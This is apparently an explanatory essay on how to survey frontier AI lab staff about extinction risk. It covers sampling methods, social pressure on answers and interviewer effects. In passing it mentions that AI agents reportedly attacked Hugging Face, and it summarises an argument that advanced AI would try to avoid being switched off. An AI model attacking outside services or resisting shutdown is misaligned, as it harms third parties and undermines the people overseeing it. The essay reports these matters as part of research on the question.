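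Two incomplete lists can give a rough total, using a method ecologists developed to count fish. Say a team finds 120 researchers at a lab through profiles and 60 through papers, with 20 people on both lists. A third of the people found through papers are also on the profile list, so that list presumably covers about a third of the lab's researchers, which puts the total at about 360. This works only if being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. Researchers who like to be visible probably both keep profiles and publish papers, which would inflate the overlap and put the true total above 360.

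### Contacts and referral chains

Most people who study lab staff recruit them through personal contacts. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them. Seven came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops, and ten from referrals and from contacts made through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

A researcher's contacts reply more often and speak more freely, but they also tend to share the researcher's outlook. A team with roots in AI safety will reach the lab employees who go to AI safety events and miss their colleagues who find the subject silly. Referrals can make this worse, because people pass on the names of colleagues they like talking to. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking for people who might "have a different angle, or disagree". That is a good way to collect a range of arguments, but it can't produce a meaningful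 percentage, because the mix of views then depends on how hard the team looked for dissent.

Respondent-driven sampling is an attempt to get valid population estimates from referral chains. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn devised it in the 1990s to study people who inject drugs, another group with no list. Researchers start with a few members of the group and give each a fixed number of coupons, often three, to hand to other members. Those recruits get coupons to hand out too, and the process continues for several rounds. The researchers record who recruited whom and ask each person how many members of the group they know.

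The researchers need each person's number of contacts because chains reach well-connected people too often. Imagine a lab where half the researchers know 40 colleagues each and put the risk at 30 per cent, and the other half know 10 each and put it at 10 per cent. The true average is 20 per cent. A long chain reaches people roughly in proportion to how many others know them, so about 80 in every 100 recruits will be well connected, and the raw average for all 100 will be about 26 per cent. The researchers correct this by weighting each answer by one divided by the person's number of contacts. The two groups then have equal total weights (80/40 = 2 and 20/10 = 2), which brings the estimate back to 20 per cent.

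The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Acquaintance is mutual, and every member can be reached from every other through some chain.
- People hand their coupons to a random selection of the members they know.
- They report their number of contacts accurately.
- The sample is small compared with the group, so that the chain doesn't run out of new people.

Respondent-driven sampling, in which participants pass coupons to people they know, assumes that the group is socially connected, that participants recruit at random from their contacts, and that the group is much larger than the sample. Lab staff probably meet the first assumption reasonably well, since people move between labs and keep their friends, although a secretive team might be hard to reach. Random recruitment is much less likely, because participants would surely give their coupons to people who won't think it odd to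 be asked about extinction. The last assumption fails in a group of a few hundred. The people with the most contacts are recruited early and those with fewer come later, so the standard weights overcorrect for the number of contacts.

Even when the assumptions hold, friends tend to agree, so each new recruit adds less information than a random draw would. A common rule of thumb is to double the sample size to compensate, but a single lab may not have enough people. The coupons also weaken confidentiality, because the person who gave Nora her coupon knows that she was asked.

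### Conferences and open links

Conferences bring many lab researchers together for a week, which makes them convenient for small studies. Before a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (a research group in Berkeley), Uuk and colleagues had 15 attendees rate an early list of safety measures. But people who attend every conference are more likely to be sampled than those who attend one a year. A survey team can adjust for this by asking respondents how many events they went to in the past year and giving frequent attendees less weight. Weighting can't make up for the absence of people who never attend, who may include those whose work is too secret to present.

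An open link lets anyone at a lab take part without the researchers having to find them. But the researchers can't control who answers or how often, so AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, includes questions in its open survey of lab staff that only an insider should be able to answer. Researchers also can't calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

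People who sign a petition also select themselves, so they may not represent lab staff as a whole. In July 2026, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a statement in which lab employees asked the US government for help in preparing to slow AI down. By 28 July, 533 signatories had given Anthropic as their employer, about a tenth of the 5,300 people on its payroll two months later. The rest may have disagreed, not seen the statement, or agreed but not signed.

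Most of the signatories gave their names, so the statement is also a public list of several hundred lab employees. It would make a very poor sampling frame, because everyone on it has already endorsed a position closely tied to the opinion the survey is meant to measure.

### Asking the employer

Labs have lists of their own staff, so a lab could invite every one of its researchers to a survey, leave out the sales team, and send reminders to working addresses. This would remove almost all coverage error, though the list could miss contractors and people who had recently left. Missing those who left because they were worried would be a serious omission, so the lab would need to invite them separately.

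Even a company with every employee's address can end up with too few useful survey answers. Anthropic cited a survey about how people used its models in a risk report that was reviewed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. The survey was about model use, so this criticism doesn't show that a lab would do equally badly with a question on catastrophe.

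The employer also decides whether to publish the results. If labs release only results they are comfortable with, the published surveys will be biased as a group even if each one is sound. An outside team could run the survey using the company's staff list, under an agreement to publish whatever it finds.

### A census or a sample?

With a complete list of, say, 400 safety researchers, a team could invite everyone or draw some of them at random. In a small population, a random sample is more precise than the usual formula suggests, because the people in it are a large part of the whole. The margin of error for a percentage is

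margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

where *p* is the share giving an answer, *n* is the number of respondents and *N* is the size of the population. The last factor is called the finite-population correction. With 200 respondents and a share near 50 per cent, the first part comes to 6.9 points, which is the margin for a very large population. For a population of 400, the correction is √(200/399), or 0.71, and the margin falls to 4.9 points. With all 400 it is zero.

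The 4.9-point margin of error applies only if the 200 were chosen at random. If the team instead invites all 400 and 200 choose to reply, it can't use that margin, even though it has the same number of answers. If 40 per cent of those 200 put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the true share among the 400 could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on what the 200 who didn't reply think.

As with the published authors, the team could instead concentrate its effort on fewer people. If it draws 100 names, 80 reply and 40 per cent of those hold the view, the share among the 100 must be between 32 and 52 per cent. Sampling error adds about 8 points either way, which widens the range to roughly 24 to 60. That is still narrower than 20 to 70, with fewer than half as many answers. But if the extra effort doesn't raise the response rate, the smaller sample is worse.

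A census is also harder to keep anonymous, because everyone knows who was asked. Suppose Nora works in a team of four, and the published results give the team's average answer as 10 per cent, so the four answers add up to 40. If her colleagues mention over lunch that they said 5, 5 and 10, they can work out that Nora said 20, even though no one has broken into the survey files or broken a promise of confidentiality. If the researchers had invited a random half of the lab and kept the names secret, her colleagues couldn't have known whose answers went into the average, and Nora could have said that nobody asked her.

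A census can also reveal who didn't reply. If the report shows that all four members of a group replied, their colleagues know that Nora, one of the four, did. If it shows that only three replied, they may start guessing who didn't. Researchers who need a census for its precision can avoid some of this by not publishing results for small groups, but then they can't report whether the safety team and the product team disagree, which may be what readers most want to know.

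### Three small surveys of insiders

Several people have surveyed such closed groups, and the best documented attempt is *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, sent two questions directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked representatives of five other organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, to pass the questions on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI risk.

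Forty-four of about 117 people answered, a response rate of roughly 38 per cent. The 117 is partly a guess. One representative gave a number from memory, and the one at OpenAI posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, told people to reply only if they fitted the description, and estimated how many fitted it. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation, but 17 of the 44 gave no affiliation that Bensinger could use when he checked who had replied, so it is impossible to say whether anyone from DeepMind answered.

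The other two surveys had simpler sampling frames. In April 2023 Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, polled its own staff and got 23 responses. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety, and reported the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

| Survey | Answers | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
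|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because of too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Same | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| Conjecture staff, 2023 | 23, with a few blanks | Extinction or similar because humans can't control advanced AI | 70% | 59% |
| Same | 23, with a few blanks | Extinction or similar from AI for any reason | 80% | 71% |
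| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

All of these medians are well above the 5 to 10 per cent that AI Impacts found among published authors. Some of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. Bensinger asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and one respondent pointed out that this could include a future far better than the present. But most of the gap probably comes from who was asked. Among the safety leaders, the lowest answer was 5 per cent, which was the typical answer in AI Impacts' first three rounds. Organisers of a summit about the risk rarely invite people who think it is negligible, and one organiser agreed that the guest list was skewed in this way.

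Bensinger's survey also shows that a well-connected insider can misjudge his own field. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80 per cent of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10 per cent chance to an outcome close to the one in his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents (58 per cent) who clearly belonged to that group did so. He thought that views had probably shifted since 2017, but also that the result cast doubt on his original claim. With 19 people the margin of error is over 20 points, so his prediction may have been closer than the result suggests. He also warned that some respondents knew he considered the risk high, which could have pushed their answers up.

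None of the three surveys gives a figure for the frontier labs. Conjecture isn't a frontier lab, the summit drew people from across the safety world, and Bensinger's respondents from OpenAI were a few volunteers from a chat channel five years ago. The Conjecture result is especially hard to learn from because the company's founder started it believing that dangerous AI was close, and people who join such a company are likely to agree with him. One reader remarked that the results would probably have looked the same whatever the true risk was, and that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence.

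## Which way does social pressure push the answers of lab staff?

Social pressure could bias a survey of lab staff in either direction, even if the survey team had a complete staff list. Employees who are worried about catastrophic risk may keep quiet to protect their careers, which would make the survey's figures too low. Others may not be worried but go along with colleagues who talk about extinction, which would make the figures too high. There is some evidence for each effect.

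### What makes a question sensitive

People don't shade every answer they give. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a respondent does so only when four conditions hold together:

- She has somebody in mind as she answers, such as the interviewer, a spouse or an employer.
- She thinks that person could learn her answer, exactly or roughly.
- She thinks that person prefers a particular answer, or would rather she didn't answer at all.
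- She expects a cost for doing otherwise. It can be embarrassment, lost money or physical harm, and it can fall on other people.

Blair and colleagues call the resulting error sensitivity bias. It includes social desirability bias, but it also covers people who don't care about approval and only want to stay out of trouble. Every condition concerns what the respondent believes, so staff can still fear punishment when their lab would never punish them, or distrust a survey that is secure.

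Nora could have several people in mind:

| Who she is thinking of | Could they learn her answer? | What she may think they prefer | Cost she may expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey team | Yes, unless the survey is anonymous | A high figure, if the team is known for worrying about AI | Embarrassment |
| Her employer | Through a leak, or from results for a small group | Hard to tell | Her job, her shares, perhaps her visa |
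| Her close colleagues | If she tells them, or from results for a small group | Whatever most of the team thinks | Her standing and friendships |
| Herself | Always | A figure that makes her job look worthwhile | Her self-respect |

Anonymity can't remove the pressure people feel to justify their work to themselves. Someone who trains models for a living may not like to admit, even to herself, that the work could kill everyone. A safety researcher may need to believe the risk is high for her career to make sense.

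Employers seem unlikely to get hold of survey responses, but staff have some reason to wonder whether they could. AIWI lists a report that OpenAI built a tool that uses internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for comment. Such a tool would be little use against a form that an employee fills in on her own phone, though she may not want to risk her job on that. Survey teams also have to check that respondents work at a lab, and *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for researchers to pledge to stop work together, concedes that there is probably no "zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address".

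It is harder to tell which answer an employer wants. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI might well kill everyone, many people called it a blunder, which would suggest that Anthropic wants its staff to sound calm. Others, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, called it marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing, which would suggest that it wants them to sound scared. Employees may be just as unsure. According to Blair and colleagues, someone who does not know what her employer prefers has no reason to adjust her answer to suit it.

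The theory also assumes that the respondent has a true answer to hide. If she comes up with a number only when asked, social pressure can affect her thinking as she chooses it, and there is no private estimate to compare it with.

### Why staff might understate the risk

The clearest example of financial pressure is OpenAI's former policy of requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) to keep shares they had already earned. The Information reports that OpenAI removed the policy after it caused an outcry in May 2024.

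Those terms applied to people who were leaving, not to survey answers as such, and Nora can put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent without criticising any company. But an employee who knew she would one day need OpenAI's goodwill to keep her shares had a reason to avoid being known as a critic. Withdrawing the policy removed that threat, although staff who remember it may still be cautious.

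Lab staff can take only limited comfort from the law. US companies cannot legally retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act contain protections for staff at AI companies. But a survey answer is an opinion about the future, and it isn't obvious that "AI may kill us all" counts as a report of wrongdoing.

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter demanding "a right to warn" the public. The dangers they named included a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction (Barrabi, 2024). According to Going Concern's *The Internet Is Rife with AI Buffoonery This Week*, thirteen people from the labs signed. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI,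 signed anonymously.

We would expect that pattern if people feared their employers. But thirteen is a small number, and the signatories had also accused AI companies of avoiding oversight. The four at OpenAI may have been happy for colleagues to know they worried about extinction, but much less happy for managers to know they had criticised the company.

Retaliation can frighten staff even if it is uncommon. AIWI's studies of named whistleblowers at technology companies found that their personal outcomes varied and were not always bad. Many founded non-profits or kept working in the field, and Shane Jones, who raised concerns about Microsoft's image generator in 2024, still works at the company. These are well-known people with public support, so their experience may not reassure an unknown engineer. Some employees also have more to lose. According to the proposal for a joint work stoppage,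 a worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job has 60 days to find another sponsor. A visa holder who thinks her survey answers could get her fired has the same deadline to worry about, even though answering a survey is a far smaller step than walking out.

Finally, warnings of extinction can hurt the labs' business. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described labs as already worried about the public's dislike of AI before their own researchers began to warn of human extinction. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argued that the warnings could lead politicians to pause data centres and could hurt both share sales. Nora may reason the same way and keep quiet to protect her colleagues' savings as much as her own.

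### Why staff might overstate it

An employee of a frontier lab who says that AI could cause human extinction is agreeing with the lab's head. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Are Trying to Find* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. His phrase may cover more than extinction, but an Anthropic employee who says 20 per cent still sounds no more alarmed than he does. One who says 0.1 per cent may have to explain why their estimate is so much lower.

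The pressure is probably strongest in safety teams, where the job is to prevent disasters and many people's friends do similar work. A member who privately doubts the risk may worry that her colleagues will think she hasn't understood the arguments. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes a September 2026 post by Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If junior staff believe this, giving a higher risk estimate is an easy way to sound senior. But senior staff may also express more concern because they know more, or because their jobs are secure enough for them to speak frankly.

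High risk estimates from lab staff may also be sincere. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, says that the extinction arguments are science fiction and that labs like them because they help to "recruit certain types of folks". If he is right about recruitment, labs have unusual employees who mean what they say. Suppose everyone on a team joined because they put the risk at 30 per cent. A survey that reports an average of 30 per cent for that team would have no sensitivity bias, but the figure would be a poor guide to what other AI researchers think.

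Speaking out can even bring rewards. Big Technology points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI companies. These might tempt someone to exaggerate in public, but an anonymous respondent can't collect them.

Both pressures can operate in the same lab. Let *p* be the share of staff who privately put the risk at 10 per cent or more, *h* the fraction of them who hide it, and *e* the fraction of the others who exaggerate. Then

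published share = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

If a fifth of worried staff hide their views and a fifth of unworried staff exaggerate theirs, a survey will find that 32 per cent are worried when the true share is 20, 68 per cent when it is 80, and 50 per cent when it is 50. Equal pressure on both groups therefore moves the result towards 50 per cent. To tell which way pressure shifts a result, we would need to know what fraction of each group misreports and how large each group is.

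When social pressure pushes two groups in opposite directions, the errors can cancel out in the total. For example, a lab might have a safety team of 100, of whom 70 are worried, and a product team of 100, of whom 30 are. If half of the unworried safety researchers pretend to be worried, and half of the worried product engineers pretend not to be, a survey will find 85 worried people in the safety team and 15 in the product team. The overall share is still correct at 50 per cent, but the gap between the teams appears to be 70 points instead of 40.

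Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, used computer simulations to study surveys in which social pressure pushes different groups' answers in opposite directions. For example, Democrats might hide a belief that there was fraud in the 2020 US election, while Republicans might feign it. They found hints of opposite biases in earlier surveys, but no differences large enough to be statistically convincing. Their examples come from political and social questions, and nobody knows whether AI labs divide in the same way.

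### Petitions, resignations and jokes

Lab staff said more in public about catastrophe in the summer of 2026 than ever before, and people on both sides have treated their statements as evidence of what insiders really think.

Roughly 1,400 lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement on slowing AI, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Two years earlier, no current OpenAI employee had signed the "right to warn" letter by name. This time the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, along with Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders.

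The 2026 group signed a very different document from the 2024 group's, so their signatures don't show that staff had lost their fear of speaking. The 2024 group criticised AI companies, while the 2026 group asked a government to support new technical and political tools and did not ask any company to slow down. An Anthropic employee took little risk by adding her name below her chief executive's, and some employees may have felt that they ought to sign.

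The signatures are also weak evidence of how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. The statement warned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them, but it gave no odds. Someone could sincerely sign it while putting the risk at 1 per cent, or put the risk at 50 per cent and refuse to sign because it asked for too little. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

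Jacob Coxon gave the most direct testimony that insiders understate their fears. He spent three years at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in July 2026, according to TechSpot. On 8 September he resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

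If Coxon is right, press interviews understate how worried senior staff are. But he didn't say how many people he meant, and he was leaving in protest. Colleagues who shared his fears were also more likely to have confided in him. His claim is also only about the press, and an executive who sounds measured in a newspaper that investors read might be frank in an anonymous survey.

Several current employees then backed him under their own names. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and Marks said extinction or something as bad could happen in the next few years. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in her personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had said he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast,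 and that he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

These posts are evidence against the strongest version of the fear story, in which nobody at a lab dares to give a high estimate. They are weaker evidence about ordinary staff. Hubinger's job is to work on this problem, and his estimate was in line with what his chief executive had already said. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon had resigned before saying that neither company was acting responsibly. With so few people, this difference may be chance, but it fits the pattern of 2024. Staff may find it fairly safe to give a probability of extinction but much less safe to say that their employer is increasing the risk.

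The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some thought the warnings were silly, according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian article about the BBC's report. Some unnamed insiders replied with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because he had offered little detail or evidence.

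Fear may explain why these sceptics stayed anonymous, just as it may explain the anonymous signatures of worried staff in 2024. It may have become awkward to laugh at extinction among colleagues who take it seriously. But some of the sceptics may have lacked permission to talk to reporters, or not wanted their names next to a joke about a former colleague's resignation. Some had already left their companies, so they may not reflect the mood inside. At least one sceptic, Meta data scientist Colin Fraser, gave his name. He argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths.

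We can't tell from these statements how common a view is, because the people who made them chose to speak and reporters chose whom to quote. In a lab with 200 worried researchers and 800 unworried ones, we would hear from 10 worried people and 4 unworried ones if 5 per cent of the worried and 0.5 per cent of the others spoke publicly. In a lab with 800 worried researchers and 200 unworried ones, we would hear from the same numbers if 1.25 per cent of the worried and 2 per cent of the others spoke. Even if everyone spoke honestly, the public record would be the same for both labs, although the second has four times as many worried researchers.

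### What people think their colleagues think

Two things could be happening in labs: preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance. Preference falsification means stating a view you don't hold because of pressure from others. Blair and colleagues give the example of people in a dictatorship who claim to support the regime more than they do. Pluralistic ignorance means that members of a group misjudge what the others think, usually because they go by what the others say and do in public. This can happen in a lab even when nobody says anything false, if people with one view keep quiet.

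The two can also reinforce each other. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers are privately worried, but 40 of the 60 claim not to be. Only 20 then appear worried. Each of the 40 thinks she belongs to a small minority, which gives her more reason to keep pretending. The same could happen to sceptics in a safety team.

Once a few people speak up, others may discover that their colleagues share their views. Blair and colleagues mention some accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall in which small protests in Leipzig showed East Germans how many others also disliked the regime. The rush of support for Coxon looks a bit like that. But some staff may have changed their minds in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Others may have said the same things for years and only now found an audience, since Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years,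 told the BBC that people had been discussing the idea for a long time and that AI staff had not suddenly become aware of it. If so, many of them already knew that some of their colleagues were worried.

A survey could help to separate these explanations by collecting three things from comparable groups of staff: an anonymous estimate of the risk, an estimate given under the respondent's own name, and a guess at what colleagues would say anonymously. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

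| What is happening | Anonymous answers compared with named ones | Guesses about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Little pressure, and people talk openly | About the same | About right |
| Staff hide their worry | Higher | Probably too low |
| Staff exaggerate their worry | Lower | Probably too high |
| Pressure differs between teams | Higher in some teams, lower in others | Wrong in different directions |
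| People keep quiet but don't lie when asked | About the same | Wrong, in either direction |

Anonymous answers measure belief imperfectly, because some people won't trust the promise of anonymity and others answer in ways that protect their self-image. They should still be closer to what people believe than a post on X.

No such comparison appears to exist for frontier lab staff, so the direction of the bias is unknown and may well differ between labs. Raising a lab survey's figures to allow for fear, or lowering them to allow for groupthink, is therefore guesswork. The evidence suggests that current employees avoid criticising their own company by name, which would make a question like "is your employer acting responsibly?" risky to ask without anonymity. For the probability of catastrophe, the best guess is that pressure pushes answers up a little in safety teams at labs whose leaders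 talk about extinction, and down where managers or teammates find the subject embarrassing. The error may be modest, since Blair and colleagues found that sensitivity bias in other populations is typically smaller than 10 percentage points.

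## What does an interviewer change?

Much of what the public knows about the fears of lab staff comes from interviews. Unlike a web form, an interviewer can notice that a respondent skimmed past the word "disempowerment", or ask what "five, maybe ten" refers to, but she can also change the respondent's answers.

Different interviewers may get different answers. Nora might say 12 to one who looks worried and 5 to one who looks bored. Interviewers may also all shift answers in the same direction, perhaps because it is embarrassing to tell any stranger that your work could kill everyone. Nora may also react to the sponsor, the organisation behind the study, whoever asks the questions. If the invitation comes from a group that often warns about AI, she may think it wants a high number, and her more sceptical colleagues may not reply.

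Hiring more interviewers reduces the error caused by differences between them, but not any bias they all introduce or any effect of the name on the invitation.

### When interviewers get different answers

Survey researchers use ρ (rho) for the share of the variance in answers that comes from interviewers. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who asks. If ρ is 0.05, interviewers account for 5 per cent of the variance and respondents for the other 95.

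Suppose *k* interviewers hold *m* interviews each, or *n* = *km* in total, and the answers have variance σ². The respondents' part of the variance averages out over all *n* interviews, which leaves (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*. The interviewers' part averages out over only *k* people, which leaves ρσ²/*k*. Adding the two gives

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the *n* answers were independent, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Having the same interviewers question many respondents multiplies this variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which survey researchers call the design effect.

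If five interviewers each do 20 interviews and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 100 interviews carry about as much information as 51 independent answers. If the answers are as spread out as they were in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the standard error of the average is 3.2 percentage points, while the usual formula would give 2.3. *The anchoring method*, a paper that Statistics Canada published, warns that analysts who ignore the interviewers will think their results are more precise than they are.

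Most measured values of ρ are below 0.05. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, a study of household surveys in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and India, gives a range of 0.01 to 0.12 for face-to-face surveys, with most values below 0.02. It also cites findings that interviewers accounted for between 3 and 25 per cent of the variance on questions about contraception in Kenya and Malawi, but about 1 per cent in Indonesia and the Philippines.

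The highest values come from Zambia, where 16 interviewers each questioned at least 60 women for an HIV-testing trial. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* reports that interviewers accounted for a sixth of the variance on average, and almost a third on questions about violence and psychological ill-health, even though they were carefully trained.

| ρ | Where it comes from | Design effect, 20 interviews each | What 100 interviews are worth |
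|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Upper end for most face-to-face surveys | 1.38 | 72 |
| 0.05 | The example above | 1.95 | 51 |
| 0.12 | Top of the usual range | 3.28 | 30 |
| 1/6 | Average question in Zambia | 4.17 | 24 |
| 1/3 | Questions on violence and ill-health in Zambia | 7.33 | 14 |

Nobody seems to have measured ρ among AI researchers. According to the abortion study, interviewers matter more when a question is complex, sensitive, non-factual, open-ended or emotional. A question about the odds of human extinction has nearly all of these features, so a ρ of 0.02 is probably too optimistic. But the Zambian figures are probably too high, because a machine learning researcher discussing forecasts on a video call is in a very different position from a woman in a border town who has to tell a stranger that her partner beats her. A ρ of 0.05 is a reasonable guess for planning a study.

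The cheapest remedy is to use more interviewers and have each do fewer interviews. With 20 interviewers doing five interviews each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect falls to 1.2, and the same 100 interviews are worth 83 independent answers. With only five interviewers and the same ρ, no number of interviews can be worth more than 100 independent answers.

Interviewers also affect who takes part. The review *Explaining Interviewer Effects* by West and Blom (2017) covers their influence on every stage of a survey, from finding and persuading people to processing the data. *Do Interviewers with High Cooperation Rates Behave Differently?* (2016) cites research in which the variance between interviewers was largest among the least and the most successful recruiters, so the interviewer who persuades the most people may not be the best one to hire. A possible reason is that persuading someone to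 take part rewards flexibility, while asking the questions requires sticking to a script. Researchers surveying lab staff should consider this, because they are likely to choose interviewers for their contacts and charm.

To estimate ρ properly, a team has to assign interviewers to respondents at random. If a safety researcher interviews her friends on the safety team while an economist interviews the product engineers, their respondents' average answers will differ even if neither interviewer influenced anyone. According to *Determinants of unit nonresponse in multi-mode data collection*, random assignment is expensive and hard to organise, so many studies adjust for the characteristics of respondents and interviewers instead. The cost should be much lower for lab staff, since video interviews require no travel.

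### Why one interviewer is not enough

Researchers estimate ρ by comparing the averages that different interviewers obtain, so a study with only one interviewer cannot estimate it.

Suppose a single interviewer speaks to 97 researchers and their estimates of catastrophic risk average 20 per cent. They might believe 20 and be unaffected by her, believe 15 and be pushed up 5 points by her alarm, or believe 30 and be pulled down 10 by her scepticism. The data would look the same in each case. Even the spread of the answers wouldn't reveal her effect, because she shifted all of them. Comparisons within the study are safer. If she found academics more sceptical than industry researchers, the gap is real as long as she affected both groups equally.

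If we assume a value for ρ, we can still estimate how many independent answers the 97 interviews are worth. At ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 2.92 and they are worth about 33, and at ρ = 0.05 they are worth about 17. These figures treat the interviewer as a random draw from everyone who could have done the interviews.

Even a large team can miss a shift that all its interviewers share. If five interviewers each add exactly 5 points, their averages will match and the estimate of ρ will be zero. To detect the shift, researchers need answers from similar people who responded without an interviewer, for example on a form.

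The best-known interview studies of AI researchers were each conducted by a single interviewer or organisation. The percentages they report therefore have an unknown error, but the studies are still useful for learning how people reason.

### When the interviewer argues a case

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) analysed 97 interviews with AI researchers. Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held the interviews in February and March 2022, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Of the interviewees, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five came from recommendations and, according to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, had thought about AI alignment "uncommonly much".

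The random selection helped less than it could have because few people accepted. Gates recalled a response rate of usually under 5 per cent, which would mean more than 1,800 invitations for the 92 interviews. The invitation mentioned Stanford and gave sample questions about the largest benefits and risks of AI, so it wouldn't have put off people who find talk of extinction silly. Gates said the people who accepted were friendly and sociable, wanted to help or to talk about their work, or wanted the money.

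During the interviews, Gates presented two arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asked researchers for their reactions. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates counted researchers as sympathetic if they said both arguments seemed valid.

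It is easier to call an argument valid than to reject it in front of the pleasant Stanford researcher who has just explained it to you. The count of sympathetic researchers therefore measures how people respond to a case for concern, rather than how many were already concerned. Gates also had a practical interest in the answers, because the analysis was meant to help predict which researchers might take up alignment work.

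Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Even if everyone else was unaffected, about 43 per cent of all 97 reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

These figures may overstate the interviews' effect. The interviewer was also the one who asked whether the interviews had made a difference, so some people may have said yes out of politeness. The question also didn't specify the direction of the effect, so someone who came away convinced that the arguments were weak could truthfully say yes. But answers given at the time of the interviews offer some support for the figures. Gates asked 58 people then whether they had changed their minds about anything, and the 24 who said they had were much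 more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49). Gates warns that 24 out of 58 overstates the share who changed their minds, because of how some people came to be asked the question and others didn't.

An hour of argument can change a respondent's views, at least by the respondent's own account. If Gates had asked for a probability of extinction at the end of each interview, the average might have applied only to people who had just talked to Gates. Interviewers who want both an estimate and a discussion should ask for the estimate first.

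Gates's comparisons between groups are less vulnerable to this problem. Researchers who rejected the arguments had lower average h-indices (a measure of how often others cite a person's papers), and those at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic. Researchers in industry and academia did not differ. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for their number, so some of those found will have arisen by chance. Gates calls the analysis by subfield "chaotic" and advises against trusting most of it.

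### Interviews within the field

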